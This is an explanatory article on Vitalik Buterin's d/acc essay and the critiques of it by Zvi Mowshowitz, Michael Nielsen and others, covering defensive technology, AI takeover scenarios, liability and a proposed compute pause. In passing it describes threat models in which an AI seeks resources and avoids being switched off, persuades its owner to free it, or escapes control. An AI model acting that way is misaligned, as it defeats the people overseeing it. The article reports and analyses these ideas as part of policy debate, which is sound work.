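# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

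## November 2023: what Buterin proposed

d/acc is a programme for deciding which technologies to develop faster. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. The name comes from Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay of about 10,000 words that he posted on 27 November 2023. Buterin wants inventors and funders to favour technologies that make people easier to protect, provided the protection does not hand power to a small group. He also asks what to do about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. That part of the essay became the subject of a dispute with Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied within days.

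Buterin created Ethereum when he was 19. It is the second most valuable blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep without a central operator. By late 2023 he was also writing at length about how societies should govern technology. Roberts (2023) praised him in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* for arguing without contempt for those who disagree. Mowshowitz writes "Don't Worry About the Vase", a newsletter that covers AI development and policy in long, frequent posts.

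### The quarrel over acceleration

Buterin was responding to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published in October 2023. Andreessen described markets and invention together as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end. In his account, falling prices leave people with money to spend, their wants never run out, and entrepreneurs invent new things to meet them. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and he called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as one of the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

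Andreessen ended his manifesto with a list of "patron saints", and the first two names were the pseudonyms of founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants people to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, one founder, "Beff Jezos", announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022; *Forbes* later revealed him to be Guillaume Verdon. The chief opponents of e/acc are the field of AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The founders of e/acc say they support work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend, but they object to letting fear determine the pace of development.

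The founders of e/acc base it on thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and they treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as cases of that tendency. They conclude that competition, not regulators, will find the best use of a new technology. They also profess no particular allegiance to biological life. Buterin sympathises with much of e/acc, but not with this last position. His essay ends by calling humans "the brightest star" in the known universe, and everything he proposes about AI assumes that humans should stay in charge of their future.

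On 17 November, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and on 21 November the company announced an agreement to bring him back, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* recounts. Buterin thought the board's purpose was sound, because somebody should be able to stop a company from endangering the world. But he called the result an abject failure, because five unaccountable people had made a momentous decision based on secret information and refused to explain it. (The newsletter lists four board members after Altman and the chairman had gone.)

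### Why AI is the exception

Andreessen could agree with most of the first part of *My techno-optimism*. Buterin argues that delaying technology usually does more harm than people realize. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century, which rises steeply despite dips during the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward. Better food, sanitation and medicine outweighed those catastrophes. He thinks American drug regulators delay treatments far too long and worries that slowing one field will slow others that depend on it.

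Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about what makes progress go well. He says that version N of a civilization's technology often causes a problem that version N+1 fixes, but somebody has to decide to build version N+1. London's air is far cleaner than it was in the Great Smog of 1952 because people worked to clean it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the research. He thinks the profit motive alone would not have led people in these directions.

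AI is harder to fit into that history. Unlike the printing press or the aeroplane, Buterin describes it as a new kind of mind that may overtake ours, as humans surpassed monkeys or multicellular life surpassed single cells. A failure might leave nobody to build the technology that would fix it. He takes this seriously because of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. An AI with almost any aim would do better with more resources and fewer threats to its safety, and humans occupy a planet full of resources and could switch the AI off. Buterin says nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of protecting us in a way that will hold up in unexpected situations.

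He calls this argument speculative, and supports it with a survey in which, he says, researchers put the chance that AI will "literally kill us all" at 5–10%. His figures are about right, but his wording is too strong. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures where people survive without any control over their fate. The median answer was 5%. A second group considered only the case in which humans fail to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Each group had only about 150 people, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 repeat with 2,778 researchers in which the medians were again 5% or 10%. AI Impacts'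 *FAQ* on the survey adds that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave 5%, so the number cannot be explained by worried researchers being more likely to reply.

Besides extinction, Buterin fears a dictatorship that nobody can end. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to illustrate that even the harshest empires had to rule through local officials and could not watch everyone. AI removes those limits. If software lets OpenAI serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, Buterin reasons, similar software could let an elite of 500, or a board of five, hold down a country. Robots would not refuse to carry out atrocities, as human soldiers and officials sometimes have. With enough surveillance, opponents would have no remote province to regroup in, and the regime might last forever.

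Because of this second fear, Buterin wanted a way to prevent an AI catastrophe without giving a few people great and secret power. Many other plans rely on such people to use that power well.

### Technologies that favour defence

d/acc rests on the offence–defence balance: how costly it is to attack compared with protecting against the attack. When protection is cheap, fewer people die and less wealth is lost, but Buterin is more interested in a political effect. He thinks free and decentralized societies survive more easily where attack is hard. Switzerland leaves large powers to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and it could keep such a loose government among dangerous neighbours partly because it is mountainous. (He gives Swiss political skill some of the credit.) The open Eurasian steppe is his opposite case.

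The same reasoning applies outside war, where better protection also leaves less for an authority to do. If computers are insecure, somebody has to hunt down hackers, which tends to mean invading people's privacy. If vaccines arrive late, governments go after those who spread the disease.

Buterin had seen how badly groups handle this kind of policing. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, through which members of the Ethereum community fund projects they regard as public goods. When some of the largest payouts in one round went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that communities can reward good things far more easily than they can punish bad ones, and that this is why even democratic organizations often leave decisions about harm to a central board. Defensive technology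 appeals to him because it reduces the number of such decisions.

Buterin credits effective altruists with the underlying idea, which they call differential technological development, or advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He describes d/acc as a rebranding of that idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. He also concedes that some technologies are hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Nuclear technology, for example, can be used for weapons, which favour attack, or for power, which favours neither side.

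He divides the work into four domains, two physical and two digital. The first, macro physical defence, covers shelter, supplies and infrastructure as well as missile shields. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine online during the war. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts. Equipment that lets people live without distant suppliers would therefore save many lives, and it would be of little use to an attacker.

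Micro physical defence is mostly protection against disease. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, pays for air filtering and other projects. Clean indoor air slows an airborne infection whether it came from a farm or a laboratory, and it works before anyone has identified the germ. Buterin imagines adding early detection and open-source vaccines that people could take as a nose spray, all within a month of an outbreak and without the need for mandates.

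Buterin's third domain is cyber defence, where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is. He promotes zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A person could use the digital signature in a passport to prove that she is a unique citizen of some country without showing which citizen she is. A website could then keep out spammers and fake accounts without collecting anyone's identity or relying on a large company to decide who is genuine.

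The last domain, info defence, covers cases where people disagree about who is attacking whom, such as disputes over misinformation. Buterin offers Community Notes as a model. This system lets Twitter users attach corrections to posts, and its algorithm favours notes approved by people across the political spectrum over notes that are merely popular, so one faction can't easily win by numbers. He admits that "defence" fits some of his examples poorly. Pol.is, software that finds points of agreement among people who otherwise disagree, doesn't protect anyone from an attacker, and he is content to describe its role as accelerating democracy.

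### The paths to superintelligence

After covering all four domains, Buterin says he has not yet addressed "the big elephant in the room", which is what happens once a machine can outthink everyone. Air filters and passport proofs could make the coming century safer and freer, but they do not settle that question. He considers two plans that other people favour, then turns to a third.

Under the first plan, one body builds the most powerful AI before anyone else can. Buterin cites a proposal for a multinational consortium to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that humans can. If the consortium went on to build superintelligence, it would have a natural path to becoming a minimal world government. A related idea is to have an AI perform a single act that makes the world easier to defend, with humans in charge from then on. Buterin's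 main practical objection is that people do not trust anyone with such power. On each of three platforms, he had run three polls asking whether respondents would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. The group was a corporation in one poll, a government in another and a multinational body in the third. Respondents preferred delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

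Buterin concedes that each poll was small but stresses how uniform the results were. Even so, nine polls of people who chose to answer him online are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. He tentatively asked whether people might accept an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, more readily than licences that favour a few companies. Models not covered by the ban might have to be open source. He did not develop the idea in 2023, but he returned to slowing AI in 2025, when he proposed a temporary cut in computing power.

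The second plan, which Buterin calls "polytheistic AI", is for many groups to build many AIs so that none becomes strong enough to dominate. It suits his politics, but he doubts that it would be a stable equilibrium, an arrangement that lasts because no participant has an incentive to leave it. He cites Ethereum, whose community has worked hard to stop any single program from running most of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people kept working to reduce it. Many ordinary markets also drift towards monopoly. Superintelligent AIs might drift faster, since an AI that can improve itself may use each improvement to make the next, and the leader's advantage could keep growing. Once the AIs are stronger than humans, nobody can restore the balance.

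Even if the balance held, Buterin still sees people ending up as pets. When he asked for fiction about superintelligence that people would like to live in, the most common answer by far was Iain Banks's Culture novels. Humans in the Culture live long and comfortable lives, but AIs called Minds make all the important decisions, and the humans who seem to act are mostly working for them. In *Star Trek* people give the orders, but Buterin thinks this could not last, because a human commander would know less than the machine and reason worse, so civilizations that let their machines decide would outcompete those that did not. The machine might also persuade people to free it. He asks readers whether, as the slave of an eight-year-old, they could eventually persuade the child to sign a paper releasing them, and his own guess is a strong yes.

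Buterin's preferred path is to merge with AI, joining human minds to machines so that people can keep up. As a modest first step, he wants tools that let an artist and the software revise a draft together, whereas most image generators in 2023 took one instruction and did the rest alone. He also likes the Open Agency Architecture, a design that splits an AI's planning, acting and interpreting into separate parts and puts human feedback between them.

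Buterin does not think such tools will be enough. He writes that unless a world government can find every small group with a few graphics processors, someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and no team of humans typing at keyboards could match it. He therefore argues that people need a closer connection to their machines. Brain–computer interfaces could cut round-trip communication time between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers, where a backup would protect them better than any armour.

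Buterin grants that this sounds weird and carries dangers. The changes may be irreversible, the powerful may get them first, and a brain implant can read and write thoughts. He therefore wants a security-conscious open-source movement to lead the work, ahead of private companies and their investors. He expects separate superintelligent AIs to make all these problems worse.

Buterin gives two further arguments for merging. If people take part in each step of a decision, they have less reason to hand the high-level planning to an AI, and the AI has less chance to do something that nobody wanted. He also observes that AI safety advocates mostly tell developers to stop, while e/acc supporters tell them they are already heroes. He thinks more developers would listen to someone who told them to keep building, and to make money from it, but to be much choosier about what they build.

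## Mowshowitz's reply: a good statement of the problem without a solution

Mowshowitz replied on 30 November 2023, three days after Buterin posted his essay. His reply was part of the fortieth issue of his weekly AI round-up, titled "A Vision from Vitalik". After two weeks of reading bitter exchanges about AI following Altman's dismissal, he called the essay the bright spot. He thought Buterin had stated the problem very well but offered solutions that "do not actually work in the case of AI".

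Mowshowitz reported that people on all sides seemed to like the essay. Those who feared AI saw that Buterin took the danger seriously, while the "acc" and his credentials won over accelerationists. The economist Tyler Cowen recommended the essay. Andreessen called it "self-recommending" and linked to notes on it by Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute. The Center for AI Safety called Buterin's view of protective technology thoughtful, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said he particularly liked the piece.

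Praise from Andreessen is weak evidence that he agreed with the essay, because his manifesto had dismissed existential risk. Some readers were also less enthusiastic than Mowshowitz suggests. In online discussion, one reader could not find a coherent general idea in d/acc, and another thought it would not unite people who also want to slow or pause certain technologies.

### What Mowshowitz accepts

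Outside AI, Mowshowitz says he is "essentially fully on board". He thinks most technologies do far more good than harm and that people lose out when they are delayed, so he wants people to develop and deploy most of them faster than current policy allows. Like Buterin, he doesn't think technology is bound to turn out well. He thinks it has so far because of which inventions happened to be within reach and because people chose to deal with the side effects, so a different kind of invention could turn out badly.

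Mowshowitz favours defensive technology because people who are easy to attack have to concentrate on conflict, which destroys a lot of value. He wants more investment in resilient supply chains and pandemic prevention. He expects surveillance to become cheap and widespread even without further progress in AI, so he values tools that protect privacy. He also likes Community Notes and prediction markets, where people bet on future events and prices serve as probability estimates. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin had praised a market on Altman's future for showing, hour by hour, how much each revelation mattered.

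Mowshowitz thinks d/acc is good advice for a person or company working on AI. They can build useful things that do not bring AGI closer, instead of stopping all work.

He also accepts the lesson that Buterin drew from Gitcoin, that decentralized systems reward benefits to others better than they restrain harms. He finds actions with both large benefits and large harms especially hard to handle. The lesson also fits AGI, although Mowshowitz does not apply it there directly. A company that builds AGI would collect much of the profit but share the danger with everyone.

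### The objection in four steps

Mowshowitz wrote his reply as a running commentary on the essay. Put in order, his argument goes like this:

1. Either nobody builds AGI, one group builds it first, or many groups build it at about the same time. A ten-year delay only postpones the choice.
2. If many groups build AGI, competition pushes each of them to let it make decisions without people. This happens even if every AGI is aligned to its owner.
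3. Keeping AI as a tool, living as its pets and merging with it are all unstable, because somebody can always gain by leaving humans out.
4. Building only AI that complements humans would avoid the problem, but it requires a collective choice. Nobody has explained how a decentralized system could make that choice without coercion.

### Zero builders, one or many

Respondents to Buterin's polls preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly. Mowshowitz objects that the delay is not a real alternative, because people will face the same decision when it ends. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) gives another reason to discount the polls. Buterin's followers tend to want an alternative to state-run currency, so it is no surprise that they oppose centralized control of AI.

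Mowshowitz is right that delay does not settle who should build AGI, but delay could still be very valuable. Researchers might use ten years to make progress on alignment, or governments might set up a body that people trust. The choice would then be the same, but each option would be more likely to turn out well. Someone who proposes a delay needs to explain what people should do with the time.

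Mowshowitz does not recommend a monopoly either. He agrees with Buterin that the first group to build AGI could probably take over, even with a safe and obedient AI, and that people do not trust any organization with that power.

That leaves many builders, but Nielsen doubts there would be many for long, because information industries are often winner-take-all or winner-take-most. If AI develops the same way, a race between many companies would end with one of them in control, and nobody would have chosen which one. The distinction between one builder and many therefore depends on how quickly a small lead becomes decisive. Mowshowitz's main argument does not depend on a single winner, however, because he thinks humans would lose control even if the rivals stayed evenly matched.

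### How competition removes people from decisions

Mowshowitz agrees with Buterin that the crews in *Star Trek* could not stay in command for long, because they would have to keep turning down massive gains in efficiency. He applies the same reasoning to a world of many AGIs, where he sees "overwhelming pressures to hand over power." He says nobody has explained to him how such a world could reach a stable equilibrium that people would accept.

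In an example with invented numbers, two firms of equal size sell to the same customers. At the first, managers approve every important decision. The second lets its AI decide and grows 5% a month faster as a result. The table shows what happens to the first firm at that growth gap and at a much smaller one of 1% a month.

| Time | Size of the automated firm compared with the other (5% advantage) | Share of the firm with human managers (5% advantage) | Share of the firm with human managers (1% advantage) |
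|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 times | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 1.8 times | 36% | 47% |
| 2 years | 3.2 times | 24% | 44% |
| 5 years | 18.7 times | 5% | 36% |

The slower firm can keep its customers by copying its rival, but then people no longer make the decisions at either firm. Both AIs have obeyed their owners throughout, which is why Mowshowitz thinks solving alignment would not be enough.

If its rival's advantage were 1%, the firm with human managers would take about 25 years to fall to a 5% share. That might be long enough for a government to notice and respond. The illustration also assumes that removing people speeds up growth, that the advantage lasts for years, and that the two firms face no common rule. A law requiring human approval at both firms would remove the advantage if competitors abroad obeyed it too. Customers might also pay more for decisions made by people.

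Mistakes by unsupervised AI could have the same effect. If the automated firm lost half its business to a blunder about every 14 months, it would grow no faster than its rival over time. But that protects human control only if the firm bears the losses from its own blunders. If other people bear them, the firm can keep growing while it does more damage.

Nielsen points out that chess programs are vastly better than people and that chess is very competitive, yet the programs show no sign of taking over the world championship. He concludes that Buterin's claim about competition is partly true but applies more narrowly than it seems. Chess fits the exceptions above, because organizers keep programs out of the championship and spectators want to watch people play. Parcel delivery is different, since customers mostly care whether the parcel arrives. Humans would find it even harder to keep their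 place in armies, because no organizer can bar an enemy from using machines.

Nielsen also suggests that competition has already taken some decisions away from people. He says developers who justify their work on AGI by asking "what if China did it first?" are already ceding a lot of agency to something larger than any human. They may dislike the race but feel unable to leave it.

One possible reply is that humans could stop making decisions but remain the owners. The automated firm's shareholders are people, and they would get rich. Elsewhere in the same issue, Mowshowitz discusses a similar forecast by the pseudonymous writer Roon, who expected human creativity to remain the bottleneck and humans to keep a share of AGI's profits and some say in governing it indefinitely. Mowshowitz asks why that would last. If many AIs compete for resources, and some keep a growing part of what they gain,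 those AIs will eventually have most of the resources. People's ownership would then protect them only while somebody could enforce it against the AIs.

Mowshowitz says that good stable outcomes may exist but that he has "so far failed to envision one". He does not claim to have proved that humans must lose, and he offers no model of the competition or measurement of how strong the pressure is. His failure to imagine a solution would be weak evidence by itself, but Buterin, whose politics favour a world of many AIs, could not find a stable version either, which makes the evidence stronger.

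It may also be too much to ask for an arrangement that lasts without effort. People maintain many institutions by continual work, as Ethereum's community does with its network. Buterin himself answers that this stops working once AIs are stronger than the people trying to restrain them. The disagreement is then about whether people can set up some lasting restraint before that point.

### Tools, pets and merging

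Mowshowitz says Buterin's gentlest proposal, software that works alongside people, would be great. But he thinks it is even less stable than the other options, because an owner can save the person's time by letting the tool finish the job alone. He believes Buterin sees this problem too.

He also finds Buterin "oddly hopeful" for supposing that humans might survive as pets. He sees no reason why that would be more stable than humans as masters. He does not elaborate, but the illustration of the two firms suggests a reason. If AIs compete with one another, an AI that uses land and energy to keep people comfortable has less left to compete with. Buterin's picture of a comfortable life under the Minds requires AIs that either do not compete in this way or are united in wanting to look after humans.

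Mowshowitz gives merging only a few sentences, calling it a confused concept that people have not thought through. He says he does not see how brain–computer interfaces would solve the problem of instability. Altman wrote about merging with machines in 2017, and Mowshowitz wanted somebody to ask him what he meant. He doubted that Altman had anything definite in mind, though he was willing to listen. He also rejected, under most definitions, a future in which humanity is a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that only starts a larger one).

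Buterin's own figures help show the difficulty. A brain–computer interface speeds up communication with the machine, but not the person's thinking. For an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, waiting one second for a human decision is like waiting about 17 minutes. A merged person who let the machine half decide would therefore outpace one whose human half insisted on being consulted, so the same pressure that removed managers from the firm would push merged people to leave decisions to the machine.

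Buterin's later stages partly answer this objection. Improved brains would think faster, and an uploaded mind might run as fast as its hardware allowed. But an uploaded mind would have to preserve a human personality while competing with AIs that engineers had designed purely for performance. Mowshowitz did not discuss uploading in his reply, so his objection is strongest against the interfaces and less developed against the more radical proposals.

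Nielsen has a different worry about merging, which is about other people rather than AIs. He thinks technology gives power to those who make the tools, even when the tools are open source. Anyone may modify their web browser in principle, but very few people have the skill and time, so most have to take what they are given. The more of a person's mind depends on technology, the more this matters. Nielsen expects that people could regain some control by asking a superintelligent assistant to rewrite the software, but not much, because specifying what you want is a difficult skill, as any film director knows. This counts against Buterin's hope that an open-source movement would keep merging safe from the powerful.

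### Who would choose the complements?

Mowshowitz says it would be amazing if people could develop only AI that complements humans, in the economic sense that each makes the other more valuable, rather than AI that can replace them. He asks how people would collectively choose to do this, "especially in a decentralized and non-coercive way", when competition pushes them the other way.

Even deciding which AI belongs in which group is hard. The same image model can help an artist with a draft or replace the artist, depending on the product a company builds around it. Nielsen sees a similar difficulty in Buterin's attempt to separate defensive from offensive technology. Many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive. A group could also kill people by withholding a vaccine, but nobody would call the vaccine an offensive weapon. Nielsen thinks it is often clearer to ask whose interest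 a technology serves, though people disagree about that too.

Even if people could agree on the classification, developers would still need a reason to follow it. Nielsen describes safety as a public good, which markets undersupply because everyone benefits whether or not they paid. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. He thinks Buterin relies largely on an appeal to values and never specifies how to change the market. His own suggestions include something like a price on carbon, or a tax on AI's harms that might fund a basic income.

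A tax of this kind would give developers a reason to cooperate, but governments collect taxes by force, so it answers Mowshowitz's question about collective choice only by dropping the condition that nobody is coerced. Buterin had not insisted on that condition. In a passage of *My techno-optimism* addressed to libertarians, he accepts government intervention as part of d/acc, at least if cultural pressure fails, to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. Mowshowitz's question is therefore hardest to answer for a purely voluntary d/acc. The more pressing question for Buterin's version is which intervention would work, and in 2023 he had only sketched one.

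Nielsen says people are quite good at deciding not to use a profitable technology, and mentions asbestos, the pesticide DDT, and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. These cases show that large industries do not always get their way. But they relied on laws and treaties as well as individual choice, and governments acted after the harm had become visible. A ban on AI that replaces humans would have to come before the worst harm, and countries would have to give up a source of economic and military power.

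### If there is only one chance

A reader made this point about timing in an online discussion of Buterin's essay, arguing that the environmental problems it cites had all existed for years before people fixed them, while people might not get a second chance with a superintelligence. The objection is sound, but Buterin had largely conceded it by treating AI as an exception.

Another reader disputed whether there would be only one chance. He thought the answer depends on how much an AI gains from extra computing power. If the gains shrink quickly, an escaped superintelligence would be only somewhat more capable than the AIs that people still controlled. Armies that had those weaker AIs and most of the world's computers and weapons could then defeat it. If the gains do not shrink, a small lead might be enough for the escaped AI to win. Defensive technology is much more useful in the first case.

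Nielsen raised a related concern a day after publishing his notes. He thinks humanity responds more strongly to worse threats, and he reads d/acc as an attempt to strengthen this feedback loop. But he fears there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivially easy to make if people knew how. No government could control them once the knowledge spread. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he calls it a good start that leaves out the central problem of how to avoid discovering them.

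In a later talk on superintelligence, Nielsen argued that the fundamental danger is the power it would confer, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily, whether or not the AI escapes control. Mowshowitz had likewise argued that obedient AIs could still lead to disaster, but he was worried about owners handing decisions to them. Nielsen was also worried about owners who stay in charge and use AIs to discover something ruinous.

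Another objection in the discussion of the essay goes to the foundations of d/acc. The objector sympathised with Buterin but feared that AI might naturally work against the things he wanted to accelerate, such as defence against manipulation. Training an AI to manipulate people is a straightforward optimization problem, because the trainer can check whether people complied. Teaching an AI to protect people is harder, since it must tell manipulation apart from honest persuasion.

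The same reader thought AI would also favour large organizations over small ones. Companies usually become harder to coordinate as they grow, but copies of one AGI could easily work together and profitably take over much larger parts of the economy. Finally, AI might speed up science more than philosophy, because trainers can check scientific answers against the facts but have no comparable test for wisdom. People would then gain new powers faster than they learned how to use them. These are predictions, and some defences may be easier than the reader feared. But if the predictions are right, people who fund defensive technology will be working against the effects of AI itself, and they will need to do more as it improves.

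## 2024 and 2025: Buterin adds liability and a pause on computing power

In 2024 Wiblin interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours and raised several objections similar to Mowshowitz's. Buterin lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction from about 10% to 8% or 9%, because AI seemed to have improved less over the past year than over the year before.

Buterin told Wiblin that critics had two main complaints about d/acc: it did not explain who would pay for defensive technology, and most of that technology would arrive too late if superintelligence was only five years away. His own forecasts ranged from five years to five hundred, so he thought it sensible to do some work for each case. Even in the five-year case, he said, the defensive projects would show what people were trying to gain time for.

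### When a lead becomes decisive

Whether many AI builders can coexist depends on how their AIs grow, and Buterin distinguished three cases. If every AI grows exponentially, their relative power stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology or a way to multiply computing power by 100. Whoever made the leap first could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else, and then take over.

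An example with invented numbers shows how different the first two cases are. One AI starts 10% more capable than another. In the exponential case, both grow at the same percentage rate. In the faster case, an AI's speed of improvement is proportional to the square of its capability, so an AI that is twice as capable improves four times as fast. In this case, an AI that starts at capability *x* reaches 1/(1/*x* − *t*) after time *t*.

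| Growth of the weaker AI so far | Stronger AI compared with the weaker (exponential) | Stronger AI compared with the weaker (faster than exponential) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 times | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.1 times | 11 times |

Even exponential growth is less safe than it looks, because the ratio stays constant only if everyone grows at the same rate. A company that cuts humans out of its decisions may grow faster, as in the earlier example of the two firms.

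Wiblin doubted, as Mowshowitz had, that merging with AI would survive such competition. He argued that someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build a machine around a bird, because the bird would slow it down. He thought merging would work only if somebody could ban AI that had no human part, and he called such a ban "a heavy lift".

Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify and intelligence is not. Much success comes from political skill, which humans evolved to have, and engineers already train AI on enormous amounts of human writing and video. But he conceded that this might be true only in the short term. Competition among uploaded minds might eventually favour those with less and less consciousness. He said his first instinct in such a world might be to board a spacecraft and leave at 99% of the speed of light. Leaving might save him, but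 it would not make that society more stable.

### Does AI favour the attacker?

Wiblin also raised the computer scientist Wei Dai's argument that AI will probably speed up research in every direction, and that if even one direction leads to a technology that strongly favours attackers, it could cause extinction. Buterin answered that strong defences in one domain can make up for weak ones in another. He said that cannons defeated castles, but he was not sure that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He thought it quite plausible that fully developed technology would suit defenders reasonably well. He was more worried about the transition, when a sudden advance tempts people to abandon diplomacy and try force.

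The example of cannons does not quite answer Dai's point. Gains elsewhere can compensate for the loss of castles because a society has time to recover and build something better, but they cannot compensate for a weapon that kills everyone the first time someone uses it.

Wiblin suggested that the answer might depend on the target, since programmers can patch software as soon as they find a flaw but nobody can change the human body so easily. Buterin wanted machines to stand between people and the threat, as some cryptocurrency wallets already do when they warn a user about a scam. In biology he expected sudden advances on both sides. Much better air purification would help defenders, while nanotechnology might let attackers get around it. He allowed that some sectors might also have to slow down.

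At this stage Buterin thought the means of slowing AI would be very dangerous. He told Wiblin that a pause would probably need something close to global government, because an AI one step short of a deadly superintelligence could earn trillions of dollars or help a country take over the world. An institution strong enough to stop people from building it could also stop other things, such as genetic engineering to make humans more intelligent, which Buterin favours. Many factions would try to seize control of the institution.

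### The admission of January 2025

Buterin returned to the problem in *d/acc: one year later*, posted on 5 January 2025. He wrote that the most compelling argument against his first essay came from the AI safety community. It held that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the world cannot rely only on speeding up good technology and must also "slow down the bad". He admitted that he had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He now asked which regulation he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away.

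Mowshowitz replied that month in *AI #99*, another issue of his newsletter. He called Buterin's "least convenient world" the baseline.

They also disagreed about what had gone wrong with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Both rejected the complaint that it threatened open source. But Buterin thought the bill was fitted too closely to the technology of the day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million, and newer models used more of their computing power when answering questions, which a threshold based on training costs would miss. Mowshowitz answered that critics object either way, saying that flexible rules give officials too much discretion and that simple ones will soon be out of date. He took DeepSeek's success as a sign that the bill did not go far enough. He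 added that rules requiring companies to share information would not go out of date so easily.

Buterin also believed that militaries were the most likely source of a catastrophe and that governments would exempt them from any safety law. Mowshowitz called this a confusion. He did not expect a military to train its own leading AI soon, and he saw no reason to assume that it would be exempt.

### Liability

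Buterin's first policy was to let people sue when AI causes harm. He considered liability for users, "deployers" who offer AI as a service, and developers. He preferred user liability because the user decides what the AI does. A user who might have to pay for damage will want a tool that keeps checking what she intends, which is the kind of AI Buterin wants people to build. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, but he pointed out that the average customer of an AI company could pay something, so developers would still have a reason to sell products that keep customers out of court. Since that might not be enough, he also accepted liability for deployers and developers.

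Buterin then suggested a "tax" on control. The law could require people who keep control of what they build to use some of that control, say 20%, for public purposes. People who build things they do not control would be exempt. Mowshowitz called this "completely backwards". A company that irreversibly released a dangerous model would owe less than one that could still switch its model off. Buterin's principle makes sense as a check on concentrated power, since a company that controls a system can use it for the public's benefit. But when the danger comes from the release itself, the law should discourage the release. Buterin thought the most powerful models would probably be closed anyway, and Mowshowitz objected to relying on that.

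Buterin's most unusual idea was to hold people liable if an AI takes over their equipment, for instance by hacking it, and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. Everyone who owned a computer or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure it. Mowshowitz compared this to billing people whose computers a virus had added to a criminal network. He granted that the incentive would work, perhaps because everyone would have to buy insurance and insurers would demand monitoring by AI, but the prospect appalled him.

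Mowshowitz thought liability was helpful but inadequate for catastrophic and existential risks. A company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Buterin acknowledged that lawsuits would not restrain militaries.

Liability would make an automated firm pay for the damage its mistakes cause, which removes one of its advantages over a firm with human managers. But if the AI breaks no law and runs the business better, nobody has grounds to sue, and the pressure to remove human managers remains. Liability needs less central direction than licensing because courts act after harm is done, and no official has to approve each model in advance. It still depends on governments to enforce judgments, and a company in a country without a liability law could ignore it.

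### The soft pause

If liability was not "muscular" enough, Buterin would go for a temporary worldwide cut in computing power. In *d/acc: one year later* he mentioned simple versions, in which owners register their hardware and authorities verify its location, and then outlined a more advanced one:

1. Manufacturers build a trusted chip into new industrial-scale AI hardware. Consumer devices do not need one.
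2. Once a week, the chip checks for signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any signature is missing, the hardware stops.
3. The signatures do not identify a device, so the same three keep every machine running. The chip could also demand proof that they had appeared on a blockchain.
4. In normal times all three bodies sign. If an AI close to superintelligence starts to do things that risk catastrophe, they can withhold their signatures and cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years.
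5. Inspectors visit sites at random to check that owners are complying.

Buterin argued that computing power was a good target because it had been important to the quality of AI through several generations of the technology. He thought a 90–99% cut in supply could decide whether people managed to stop a runaway AI. He also expected people to make good use of the extra time, writing that a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

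Buterin's shared signatures are meant to prevent favouritism. If governments enforced a pause by ordering data centres to close, each could make an exception for its own army. Under his scheme, the signing bodies could not keep one army's machines running without doing the same for everyone else's. He also thought the weekly check would be annoying enough to stop governments from extending it to laptops.

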